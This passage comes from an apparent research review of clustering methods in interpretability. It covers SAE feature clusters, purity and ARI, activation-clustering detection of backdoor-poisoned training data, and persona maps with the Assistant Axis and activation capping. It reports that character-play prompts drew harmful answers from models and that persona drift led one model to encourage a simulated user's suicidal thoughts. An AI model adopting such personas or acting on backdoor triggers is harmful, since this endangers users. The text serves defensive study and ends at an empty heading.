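HDBSCAN left most features unclustered, including more than 90 per cent in every layer of Gemma. In the best layer of GPT-2 Small, about 35 per cent of features belonged to a cluster. The settings were also permissive. In the run that the team used to show how clusters change across layers, a cluster needed only three features.

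An unclustered feature isn't necessarily part of a continuum, since its direction may be far from all the others. Either way, these results don't support the idea that the whole dictionary divides into modules.

Some of the clusters that HDBSCAN did find are very coherent. One in the first layer of GPT-2 Small had 17 features that all responded to words for compass directions, such as "northern" or "West". Another had eight features that responded to days of the week and the word "yesterday". The study did not compare these clusters with random directions, but random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so clusters like these are unlikely to arise by chance.

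A more plausible concern is that the clusters reflect how the autoencoder divides up concepts. Team Steer suggests that the compass cluster may be a single concept that the autoencoder has split into many features. Clustering would then reassemble one feature instead of finding a module made of several.

To judge whether clusters were interpretable, the team gave GPT-4o mini the texts that activated the features most strongly and asked it to explain first single features and then whole clusters. Its explanation for one cluster of 11 features was cooking. Six of the individual explanations for those features mentioned food or cooking, while the others mentioned things like punctuation, numbers or spatial relationships.

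The team takes this as a sign that the cluster reveals what the separate explanations missed. It could also mean that GPT-4o mini described the majority and ignored the rest. Asking the model to explain random groups, or to identify a feature added from elsewhere, would help distinguish these possibilities. The post discusses only a few chosen clusters, so it doesn't show what share of clusters is interpretable.

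### Features that fire in the same documents

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) group features that tend to fire together, then check whether features in the same group have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. Two features counted as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the block, even on different tokens. They measured how strongly each pair was associated and applied spectral clustering. They call the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

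When the researchers asked for two lobes, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Asking for a third mostly split the English lobe into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The researchers chose the number of lobes, so that number is not a finding, but the code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence they tried.

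The clustering used no information about the features' directions, which makes the next step a real test. Li and colleagues carried it out in two ways:

- **Comparing two clusterings:** they clustered the features again by direction and measured how much one set of labels revealed about the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for randomly permuted labels.
- **Predicting the lobe:** they trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features it had not seen. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

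These results show that whether features fire together is related to their directions. But with thousands of features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. The researchers also limit their claim to lobes at a "coarse enough scale".

Neither null model tests for a gap between lobes, so a continuum of features could pass both tests if neighbouring features tended to fire together and point in similar directions. The researchers' two-dimensional maps of the lobes cannot settle this either, because t-SNE, which produced them, preserves neighbourhoods better than the distances between them. A more direct test would measure whether co-occurrence between features drops abruptly near the border between two lobes or declines at the same rate as elsewhere.

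At a finer scale, Li and colleagues had less success. They subtracted pairs of feature directions from each other and ran k-means on the differences, hoping to find a cluster for each relationship, such as that between a country and its capital, but found mostly noise. They then turned to the model's activations for word pairs with known relationships and removed directions that carried irrelevant information, such as word length. This made the clusters much tighter. However, they chose the directions using linear discriminant analysis, which takes the known groups as input and looks for directions that separate them. The clusters could therefore be a product of this step unless the same directions also separate word pairs that weren't used to choose them.

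## Clustering inputs whose true groups are known

Clusters of neurons or SAE features are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which groups a network ought to contain. Clusters of inputs are easier to check because researchers can choose inputs from known categories. They cluster the activations those inputs produce without using the category labels, then compare the clusters with the labels. Statisticians call this external validation. Internal validation, such as a silhouette score, evaluates clusters using only the positions of the points.

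### Purity and the adjusted Rand index

Purity is the simplest measure of agreement. We give each cluster the label that is most common among its members, then calculate the share of inputs whose label matches their cluster's. Splitting a cluster never lowers purity, and purity reaches 100 per cent if every input has its own cluster.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) also penalises unnecessary splits, because it counts pairs of inputs. Let N be the number of all pairs, C the number that share a cluster, L the number that share a label, and S the number that share both. If we shuffled the labels, we would expect E = C × L / N pairs to share both. Then

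ARI = (S − E) / ((C + L)/2 − E)

The index is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for shuffled labels. Suppose we cluster 12 sentences, six about arithmetic and six about cats. Of the 66 pairs of sentences, 30 share a topic.

| Clusters (arithmetic + cats) | Purity | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| 6+0, 0+6 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5+1, 1+5 | 83% | 0.39 |
| 3+0, 3+0, 0+3, 0+3 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Twelve clusters of one sentence | 100% | 0 |
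| One cluster of 6+6 | 50% | 0 |

In the second row, each cluster has six members, so C is 30 and E is 30 × 30 / 66, or 13.6. Each cluster has five sentences on its main topic, which make ten pairs, so S is 20 and the ARI is 6.4/16.4. The third row scores about the same, although none of its clusters mixes topics. A middling ARI can therefore mean either that the clusters mix categories or that they split categories more finely than the labels do.

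### Looking for poisoned training data

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used this design to find tampering with training data. In the attack the researchers studied, someone adds images of stop signs with sticky notes on them to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a sticky note for a speed limit sign. The researchers expected poisoned and legitimate images to produce different activations because the network gives them the same label for different reasons.

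Researchers recorded the activations of a network's last hidden layer, separated them by label, reduced them to ten dimensions and ran k-means with k set to 2. When 10 per cent of the images in a handwritten-digit dataset were poisoned, the clusters sorted 99.97 per cent of images correctly. Calling every image legitimate would have been about 90 per cent accurate, but the F1 score, which accounts for both missed poison and false alarms, was also above 99.9 per cent. Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of only 16 per cent, so the separation came mostly from the network's processing. On road signs and film reviews, the clusters separated poisoned from legitimate examples perfectly.

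A defender doesn't have those labels, and k-means splits even a clean class into two clusters. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a way to tell whether either cluster contained poisoned data. Two of their rules assume that poisoned data form a compact minority. One flags an unusually small cluster, and the other flags the smaller cluster if the silhouette score is high.

Their own results show that these rules leave little margin between clean and poisoned classes. A clean class of fours split 30 to 70, while a class of warning signs with 30 per cent poison split 29 to 71. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for ten clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for the same classes with poison.

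A third rule worked better. The researchers removed a cluster, trained a new network without it, and checked how that network classified the removed images. Legitimate images mostly kept their label, while poisoned ones mostly received the label of the class they came from. The ratio of the first outcome to the second was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The other two rules depend instead on the size and shape of the clusters.

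Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. K-means still separated the poison almost perfectly. The three legitimate digits were much closer to one another, which the researchers attribute to the network never needing to tell them apart. Clustering can therefore miss categories that are obvious to a person if training gave the network no reason to distinguish them.

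Later work found that poisoned inputs do not always form a compact minority. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and legitimate data sometimes fail to separate in a network's activations. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores for clean sets of images overlapped with those for sets containing backdoor samples, and many clean sets scored higher. The near-perfect results of 2018 were therefore specific to the attacks tested.

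### Clusters that match tasks but not variants

A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that can reproduce the network's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually average over all the examples of a task and extract one circuit, which assumes that the network handles every example the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) cluster the examples first and extract a circuit from each cluster.

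For each example, they estimate how much every connection contributed to the model's answer and keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total. They then cluster these sets, rather than the activations themselves, by reducing them to 20 dimensions with PCA and running k-means. They choose the number of clusters with the gap statistic.

The researchers mixed about 1,000 prompts from up to four tasks: working out which of two people received something, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. Each task came in several variants, such as sums written in symbols or in words. They left out tasks that a model could not do reliably.

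| Model | Tasks | Variants | Clusters | Clusters with only one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13 | 11 | 11 |

Purity by task is 100 per cent for all three models. The ARI would be much lower, because there are more clusters than tasks. GPT-2 had four clusters for one task and three for the other, so its ARI would be about 0.29 if the clusters within each task were equally large.

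The clusters don't match the variants either: they were too fine in some places and too coarse in others. On Llama, three variants of addition each had their own cluster. On GPT-2, prompts that used letters instead of people's names were spread over two clusters, and the sequence clusters mixed repeated sequences of different lengths.

The variants are only a human guess about which prompts the model handles differently, so these mismatches may not be errors. Rai and colleagues tested that guess by extracting a circuit from one variant and measuring how much of the model's behaviour it reproduced on another. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

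On Llama, clustering exactly separated sums in symbols from sums in words, but the circuit from each group worked about as well on the other group as that group's own circuit did. The circuit from the symbols scored 1.00 on sums in words and 0.93 on sums in symbols, while the circuit from the words scored 0.97 and 0.90. The two circuits shared only about a third of their combined connections, so the clusters do reflect a difference in which connections scored highest.

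The opposite happened with questions about the first and last boxes in a list of eight. On Llama, the circuit for the first box scored 0.52 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for the last box scored 0.91. This suggests that the model handles the two kinds of question differently. Yet the paper's breakdown of the mixed clusters puts both kinds in one cluster, though a later passage says the clusters distinguish them. When the researchers clustered only questions about boxes in different positions, one cluster contained only questions about the first box, and another contained 67 questions about the last box and 15 about the one before it.

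For experiments within a single task, Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the true number of variants. The gap statistic had typically returned about ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. Their single-task results therefore show how well the method can recover variants when given the correct number.

They also compared the clusters with random splits of the same sizes. In seven of 136 comparisons, neither variant's circuit worked well on the other variant. In those cases, 87 to 100 per cent of the prompts were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent under random assignment. In the remaining comparisons, circuits extracted from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than those from random splits. The method is most reliable when the differences are large. Agreement with the labels does not by itself show which divisions are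 important in the model.

### Regions at any resolution

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) describes a method with a single setting that controls the level of detail. The method subtracts a common centre from the activations, scales them to the same length, and processes them one batch at a time. An activation joins the region of the nearest existing exemplar if the two are close enough, and otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars.

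Exemplars are real activations, and they never move. Rumbelow rejected the usual alternative, which is to represent each cluster by a running average of its members, because an average may not resemble any activation that the model produces and so can be hard to interpret. An average also moves as the cluster grows, and this changes which activations join the cluster next. In practice, the movement often led to huge clusters that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data.

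The distance threshold is a percentile of the distances between pairs of activations in a sample. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had 203 regions with the threshold at the tenth percentile, 5,129 at the second, and 20,295 at the first. Rumbelow presents it as an advantage that the data determine the number of regions once the threshold is set. But the method would also divide a continuum into regions. On the evenly filled line from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.1 would give between five and ten regions, depending on the order in which the points arrived.

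A small experiment shows how the threshold interacts with the choice of labels. Rumbelow made 300 prompts of the form "42 (blue) red", using every ordered pair of different colours from red, blue and yellow, and clustered the activations at the last token. We can label these prompts by their final colour, which gives three groups, or by the ordered pair, which gives six.

| Threshold (percentile) | Regions | ARI with final colour | ARI with colour pair |
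|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Both sets of labels are correct, and the activations contain information about both. Dividing the activations into three regions matches one set perfectly but the other only moderately well. With unlabelled data, a researcher could not make this table to see which threshold suits which grouping.

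The same issue arises with real prompts. Rumbelow clustered 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless requests without using those labels. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and behave like an assistant, 99 per cent of harmful requests in Gemma and 100 per cent in Llama fell into regions that held only harmful requests, at the layer where each model separated the two groups best. Gemma had 37 such regions and Llama had 91, though the total number of regions was almost the same. Both partitions fit the label "harmful", so the label gives no reason to prefer either number.

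In the models before tuning, where this separation was much weaker, shuffling the labels removed almost all of it. This is good evidence that the separation isn't just a product of having many small regions. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so their wording might also have differed, but k-means on word frequencies, with a similar number of clusters, put only 27 per cent of harmful requests in wholly harmful clusters.

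### What the evaluation scores measure

Rumbelow also tested whether the regions could detect 500 named concepts, such as references to debugging. For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled examples to choose a region, then tested it on other texts. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled activations | 0.946 |
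| Region average, 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE feature chosen in the same way | 0.911 |
| Region exemplar, 5,796 regions | 0.832 |

This is a strong result for a method that needs about a thousandth as many activations as building the SAE did. It is weaker evidence about the regions' boundaries, because the test ranks each text by the distance from its closest token to the region's average or exemplar, even if that token lies outside the region. Averages also beat the fixed exemplars at every threshold tested. Word counts score almost as well, so many of these concepts must be easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

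Another test did use region membership. Classifiers were trained to predict attributes such as topic or sentiment from the fraction of a text's tokens that fell into each region. With 203 regions, they reached 82 per cent of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations, and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5 per cent. Guessing would give part of that accuracy, so the percentages overstate how much information the regions keep. Accuracy rose with each of the three increases in the number of regions, with no sign of a natural number.

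The boundaries also depend on the order of the data. Rumbelow rebuilt the regions with the data in five different orders and paired up the most similar ones. To predict which regions would survive, Rumbelow ranked them using a statistic from a single build that is high when a region has many members pointing in similar directions. Averages of the top-ranked fifth had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across rebuilds, and those of the bottom fifth about 0.6. Small, dense regions tend to survive because any member makes a good exemplar, whereas the boundaries in an evenly filled area are arbitrary. Stability might therefore help locate dense groups, although regions with more members also tend to be more stable because their averages are less noisy.

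### A radio receiver with no separate groups

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a network that decodes radio signals. They simulated the signals, so they knew the physical conditions behind each one, including the signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the signal relative to the noise). They summarised each signal's activations in a layer and clustered the summaries with HDBSCAN.

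With the settings that earlier work recommended, the original version of the method left 59 to 97 per cent of signals unclustered. When the researchers changed the settings to include more signals, nearly all of them fell into one large cluster. Two measures of cluster quality were close to zero. One compares density within and between clusters, and the other measures how long clusters persist as the density threshold changes.

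Two-dimensional maps of the activations instead showed a continuous path ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This is physically plausible, because traditional receivers also adjust gradually to noise rather than switching between modes for good and bad signals. The network seems to have learned the signal-to-noise ratio, the most important property of its inputs, without sorting them into types.

The share of unclustered points is weak evidence for a continuum on its own. The same method left 73 to 95 per cent of photographs unclustered in an image classifier, where one might expect groups. The maps may also mislead, because UMAP, the technique that produced them, can distort the data, and a different way of summarising the activations gave two paths that joined where the signal was weakest. The case for a continuum rests on the combination of poor cluster scores, an ordering by signal-to-noise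 ratio under both kinds of summary, and a physical reason to expect a continuum.

The clusters were still useful for recognising unfamiliar signals. Tuononen and colleagues tested signals from conditions outside the training range, and their improved version of the method assigned only two of these to a cluster, compared with 79 per cent of familiar signals. They treat this as indirect support for the quality of the clustering. But one large cluster with empty space around it is enough to pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that the familiar signals form separate groups.

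Comparing clusters with labels might not have revealed the continuum either. If the researchers had labelled the signals as weak, medium or strong and run k-means with k set to 3, the algorithm might have divided the path in roughly the same places as the labels. Purity and the ARI would then have been high, even though no boundaries separate the three groups.

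## Maps of personas in activation space

No one has a set of correct labels for the characters a language model can play, so most researchers who study personas represent each character as a point in activation space and look for the directions in which the points differ. The characters might form separate groups, or they might vary gradually from one to the next, as the radio signals did.

### From 275 roles to a few dimensions

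Lu and colleagues mapped personas in three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They collected 1,200 responses for each of their 275 roles, using questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another model then classified each response as fully assuming the role, showing some of its attributes while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all.

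Lu and colleagues averaged the full and partial performances separately, provided there were at least ten of each. A role such as *robot* could therefore produce two role vectors, which is why the models have more vectors than roles. The last column of the table comes from a second run, which used 240 traits such as *calm* and *flippant* instead of roles.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance, roles | Components for 70% of variance, traits |
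|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These are small numbers for models whose activations have thousands of dimensions. Only the first component is clearly the same in all three models. It has roles such as *bard* and *ghost* at one end and *evaluator* and *consultant* at the other, and the roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 between any two models. The second component runs from collective characters, such as *hive*, to individual ones in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. The third component differs even more between models.

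The researchers also examined 18,777 Assistant responses from a public collection of chats. The components of persona space accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the activation variance in these responses, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax.

For comparison, 19 random directions in Llama's 8,192-dimensional activations would account for about 0.2 per cent of the variance on average. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and directions that separate topics might account for as much variance as directions that separate roles. A component that distinguishes a poet from an analyst may also distinguish a poem from a report, so some of this variance may not be variation in persona.

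### Where the Assistant lies

To place the Assistant on the map, Lu and colleagues asked each model the same questions without a role and averaged the activations. They then scaled each component so that its two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was roughly in the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

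The Assistant has close neighbours, including *generalist*, *interpreter* and *synthesizer*. This suggests that it is at the edge of a range of characters rather than separate from them. However, the models usually still called themselves AI systems when playing roles of this kind. Some of these neighbours may be the Assistant doing a particular job, and if so, their closeness is weak evidence about whether a gap separates the Assistant from other characters.

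The first component led to a more direct measure, the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in every model. We can draw such an axis between the averages of any two groups, even if no boundary separates them.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the map in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. They fed the base version of Gemma the responses the trained version had written, then repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the trained version.

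They conclude that the axes probably come from the first stage of training. But both versions processed the same text, so the comparison shows only that they represent a bard's answer in similar ways, not that the base model would produce the same range of characters in its own writing.

A steering experiment avoids this problem. The researchers added the Assistant Axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The direction therefore already had a related meaning before either model was trained as an assistant.

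### Steering, drift and capping

Steering the trained models away from the Assistant made them more likely to fully adopt a role. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles close to the Assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" When told to be an economist, Qwen still answered as a language model without steering, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Stronger steering often led to mystical, theatrical prose.

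Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to misuse. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. These prompts drew harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for the same requests without a character. Steering lowered the success rate considerably, mostly through harmless answers rather than refusals.

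Models can also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The target models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three target models and all three simulated users.

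The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's earlier position. If so, a persona persists only weakly from one turn to the next, which is evidence against basins of attraction. Adding the previous position to the regression would test this better, because each message is itself a reaction to earlier replies.

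Average drift across 100 conversations can't show whether personas change gradually, because the average would slope smoothly even if the model jumped to another persona at a different turn in each conversation. Individual conversations are more informative. In several that Lu and colleagues describe, the model's position declined slowly over many turns, although they chose these examples to illustrate drift.

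Distance from the Assistant is also only a rough guide to behaviour. After Qwen played a role in the first turn, its position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at between 0.39 and 0.52. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the Assistant, but *demon* led to more harm, so distance alone can't distinguish the two characters.

Activation capping uses the axis to limit drift. If h is an activation vector, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest permitted position, the new activation is

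h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, an activation with a position of 7 is unchanged, while one with a position of 2 moves 3 units towards the Assistant. With caps at several layers, harmful responses to the character prompts fell by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, with almost no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, the uncapped Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version identified them as signs of serious distress.

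The researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these same prompts and tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new ones. They picked the cap from four percentiles of observed positions, based on how well each balanced safety and performance. Capping therefore doesn't require a gap around the Assistant, so its success isn't evidence that one exists.

### What averages and components leave out

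Because role vectors are averages, they can look well separated even when single responses overlap heavily. If two roles differ by half a standard deviation along some direction, their averages over 1,200 independent responses each would be about 12 standard errors apart, but guessing the role from a single response would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

Averaging can also hide groups. If a model plays a ghost convincingly in half its responses but still sounds like a consultant in the other half, the average may fall where no single response does. Averaging full and partial performances separately reduces this problem. But if the performances form a continuum, this produces two points with a gap between them, even though the responses themselves have no such gap.

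The list of roles affects the components as well as the gaps. For two equally tight groups of roles a fixed distance apart, the variance between them is greatest when they are the same size, and 64 per cent lower when one group makes up only a tenth of the list. A list with few supernatural characters might therefore have a different first component. The first component for traits is similar, which is some reassurance, but Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write both lists.

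The map also covers only characters that a model adopts when told to. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that these characters keep SAE features of the Assistant that characters in stories lack. Lu and colleagues suspect that their roles miss some dimensions of persona and that a straight line is too simple to describe the Assistant.

PCA does not detect gaps between groups of roles. Lu and colleagues plot how the roles are distributed along each component but do not test whether the distributions have more than one peak. Beckmann and Butlin likewise treat whether the space has few dimensions and whether it has discrete regions as separate questions.

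### Layers and overlap

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, asked where in a network personas differ most. They studied 14 personas: five based on personality traits, five on ethical theories and four on political views. For each one, they gave three language models 300 statements that the persona would endorse and 300 that it would not, and recorded the activations at the last token of each statement.

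The two sets of statements differed strongly only in the last third of the layers, and most in the final one. Lu and colleagues chose the middle layer, but the models in the two studies were doing different things. Reading "I support marriage equality" does not require a model to adopt a liberal persona, and the last layers mainly prepare the next token. Even if the final layer separates opinions best, another layer may be better for mapping the characters a model plays.

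Cintas and colleagues also searched Llama 3's final layer for the units most distinctive of each persona. The ethical personas shared the most units, 17.6 per cent of the layer's 4,096. The political personas had the most unshared units, between 2.1 and 5.5 per cent of the layer. The researchers conclude that political views are in more distinct regions, while ethical views such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism share activations.

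This is modest evidence that some personas are easier to tell apart than others. But two personas that share units could still occupy different regions, because those units could be active at very different levels for each. Personas with units of their own could still lie on a continuum, with some statements activating both sets. A classifier that used only the selected units performed as well as one that used all of them, which confirms that these units carry the relevant information but doesn't show whether there is a gap between personas.

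### Two thousand personas on a curved surface

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) treat personas as points on a continuous surface. They gave three smaller models about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters, and asked each persona 40 questions. They averaged the activations at the last token of the answers, then subtracted the activations of a model with no persona.

The researchers first estimated the surface's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a point can move without leaving the surface. One of their methods measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet, and about 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. The estimates ranged from 15 to 23, depending on the model, layer and method.

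These figures are compatible with the 4 to 19 components that Lu and colleagues report, which cover only 70 per cent of the variance and describe different models. A curved shape can also span more dimensions than it has, as a one-dimensional circle does in a plane. But intrinsic dimension doesn't help us choose between groups and a continuum, because two separate balls have the same number of dimensions as one ball.

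To measure distance along the surface, Xu and colleagues linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through these links. They made movement cheaper in directions where personas commonly vary. They then tested whether this distance could identify which of two personas behaved more like a third:

| Model | Straight-line distance | Distance along the surface |
|---|---|---|
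| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.8% | 65.9% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The improvement is consistent, but the comparisons should have been easy, because the less similar persona's behaviour always differed at least three times as much as the other's. Even the better measure was wrong about a third of the time, so the map matches behaviour only loosely.

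The links are a weak test of whether personas form separate groups. If personas formed a few large groups with wide gaps between them, the network could split into disconnected pieces. Xu and colleagues report no such split. But each persona has roughly 100 links, so any group with fewer members than that would link to other groups however wide the gap.

The surface they describe shows hints of grouping. Professional personas formed dense, partly overlapping clusters, while fictional characters occupied neighbourhoods separated by large gaps. Demographic personas overlapped with both. This impression comes partly from t-SNE plots, which can exaggerate gaps. The fictional characters also came from a different source, so the way their descriptions were written might have set them apart.

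2,000 points are also very few for a space with about 20 dimensions. If we scattered them evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre would typically be about two thirds of the way to the surface. Every persona would have a lot of empty space around it even if the personas formed a continuum.

Xu and colleagues checked whether uneven density explained the differences in curvature. They compared personas in equally dense regions and found that professional and fictional characters still differed. They also report a correlation of 0.08 between density and curvature in Llama and call it non-significant, although a correlation of that size would normally be significant with about 2,000 independent points. Curvature describes how neighbourhoods spread apart or draw together, and a surface can have negative curvature without having a gap in it, as a saddle does.

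The best evidence for a continuum in this study comes from steering between pairs of personas. For pairs where the route along the surface was much longer than the straight line, the researchers generated conversations at ten intermediate points along each route. Human raters gave the conversations from the surface route an average naturalness score of 3.91 out of 5, and those from the straight route 3.18. So there seem to be usable characters between many pairs of personas.

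However, the surface route stays close to personas the researchers had already observed, so it might pass through a chain of small groups. The intermediate characters also did not change steadily. On these more distant pairs, Llama's personality scores moved in the expected direction in 69 per cent of cases along the surface route and 52 per cent along the straight one.

### Eight reasoning personas and their effective rank

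In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of solving a problem as a much smaller set of eight personas, including a planner, an explorer, a verifier and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They extracted a persona vector for each from opposite prompts, and stress that these directions need not be separate agents or voices.

To see how many independent directions the eight vectors span, they calculated an effective rank. If λ₁ to λ₈ measure the variation in each of eight perpendicular directions, the usual formula is

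effective rank = (λ₁ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₈²)

The effective rank is 8 if all the directions matter equally and 1 if only one matters. If the values were 4, 1, 1 and five zeros, it would be 36/18, or 2. The four models in the study had effective ranks between 1.85 and 3.74. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the persona directions partly overlap and probably occupy a smaller space.

Personas can be distinct even when their vectors have a low effective rank. Suppose eight vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.55 with one another. Their effective rank is only about 2.6 because they share a large common component, but they are still eight distinct points at equal distances from one another. The common component might just reflect what all the prompts had in common. Subtracting the average vector first, as Lu and colleagues did, would remove it.

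Other results also cast doubt on whether these directions pick out eight distinct personas. Herrmann and colleagues had a language model label each paragraph of reasoning with one of the personas, then checked whether the matching direction was the most active. In two of the four models, the directions did no better than ranking personas by how common they were. Measurements along the eight directions could help predict whether an answer was correct, but they did not clearly outperform measurements along random directions.

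The activity of the eight directions also changed more gradually over a response than the paragraph labels did. This does not establish a continuum, because the curves are averages over many responses, and abrupt switches at different times in different responses would produce the same smooth curves.

### Projections that use the labels

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest picture of separate groups in *Beyond Static Personas*. They prompted language models to show opposite sides of a personality trait, such as extroversion and introversion, in response to questions on various topics. When they plotted the activations for four topics with 1,200 questions each, questions on the same topic formed compact clusters.

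The groups in this plot are topics, not personas. Each topic includes both sides of the trait, so an extrovert and an introvert discussing the same subject belong to the same cluster. The plot supports the researchers' view that the situation affects how a model expresses personality, but it doesn't show boundaries between characters.

Wei and colleagues also used the topic labels to arrange the points. They reduced the number of dimensions with PCA, then applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the method that produced the tighter clusters of word pairs. LDA maximizes the variance between labelled groups relative to the variance within them, so it can find a real difference that PCA misses, but it can also make groups look different when they are not.

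Suppose 200 points are drawn from a single normal distribution, and half are labelled red and half blue at random. In d dimensions, LDA will find a direction along which about d/199 of the variance lies between the colours. With 100 dimensions, that is about half the variance, which puts the two averages about two standard deviations apart. With 180 dimensions, they are about six apart, and the plot shows two clean clusters. New points with random colours would not separate along that direction.

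Chance is less of a problem with 4,800 questions. If Wei and colleagues kept 100 dimensions, random labels would produce between-group shares of only a few per cent. Their data preparation is a more serious concern. For their PCA plots, they kept the neurons relevant to a topic and set the others to zero, and they say they built the LDA vectors in the same way. If they kept only the neurons selected for each question's own topic, the pattern of zeros alone could separate the topics.

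Choosing four of the 30 topics may also have removed topics that lie between those four. Even so, some clusters overlapped where the questions had related meanings. Wei and colleagues take this overlap as a sign of a "continuous latent space", so they do not interpret their plot as evidence of sharp boundaries.

Malik and ElSherief (2026) use labels differently in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*. They train a classifier to distinguish prompts with a persona instruction from prompts without one. They then remove the direction it relies on, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat, stopping just before accuracy falls to chance. Together, the removed directions form the persona's subspace. Their six personas are mostly simple behaviours, such as using emoji, writing in capitals or refusing requests.

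The number of directions depends partly on the test. The researchers used 350 mathematics problems, fewer than the thousands of dimensions in an activation vector. With so few examples, a classifier can separate its training data even if the labels are random, so its accuracy is meaningful only when measured on new prompts.

The subspaces affect behaviour. Reducing the activations' component in these subspaces significantly weakened five of the six personas in Llama 3. The weakening was gradual, which suggests that a persona can be present to different degrees. But the labels recorded only whether an instruction was present, so the extraction can't show how common intermediate degrees are in normal use.

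### What a direct test would involve

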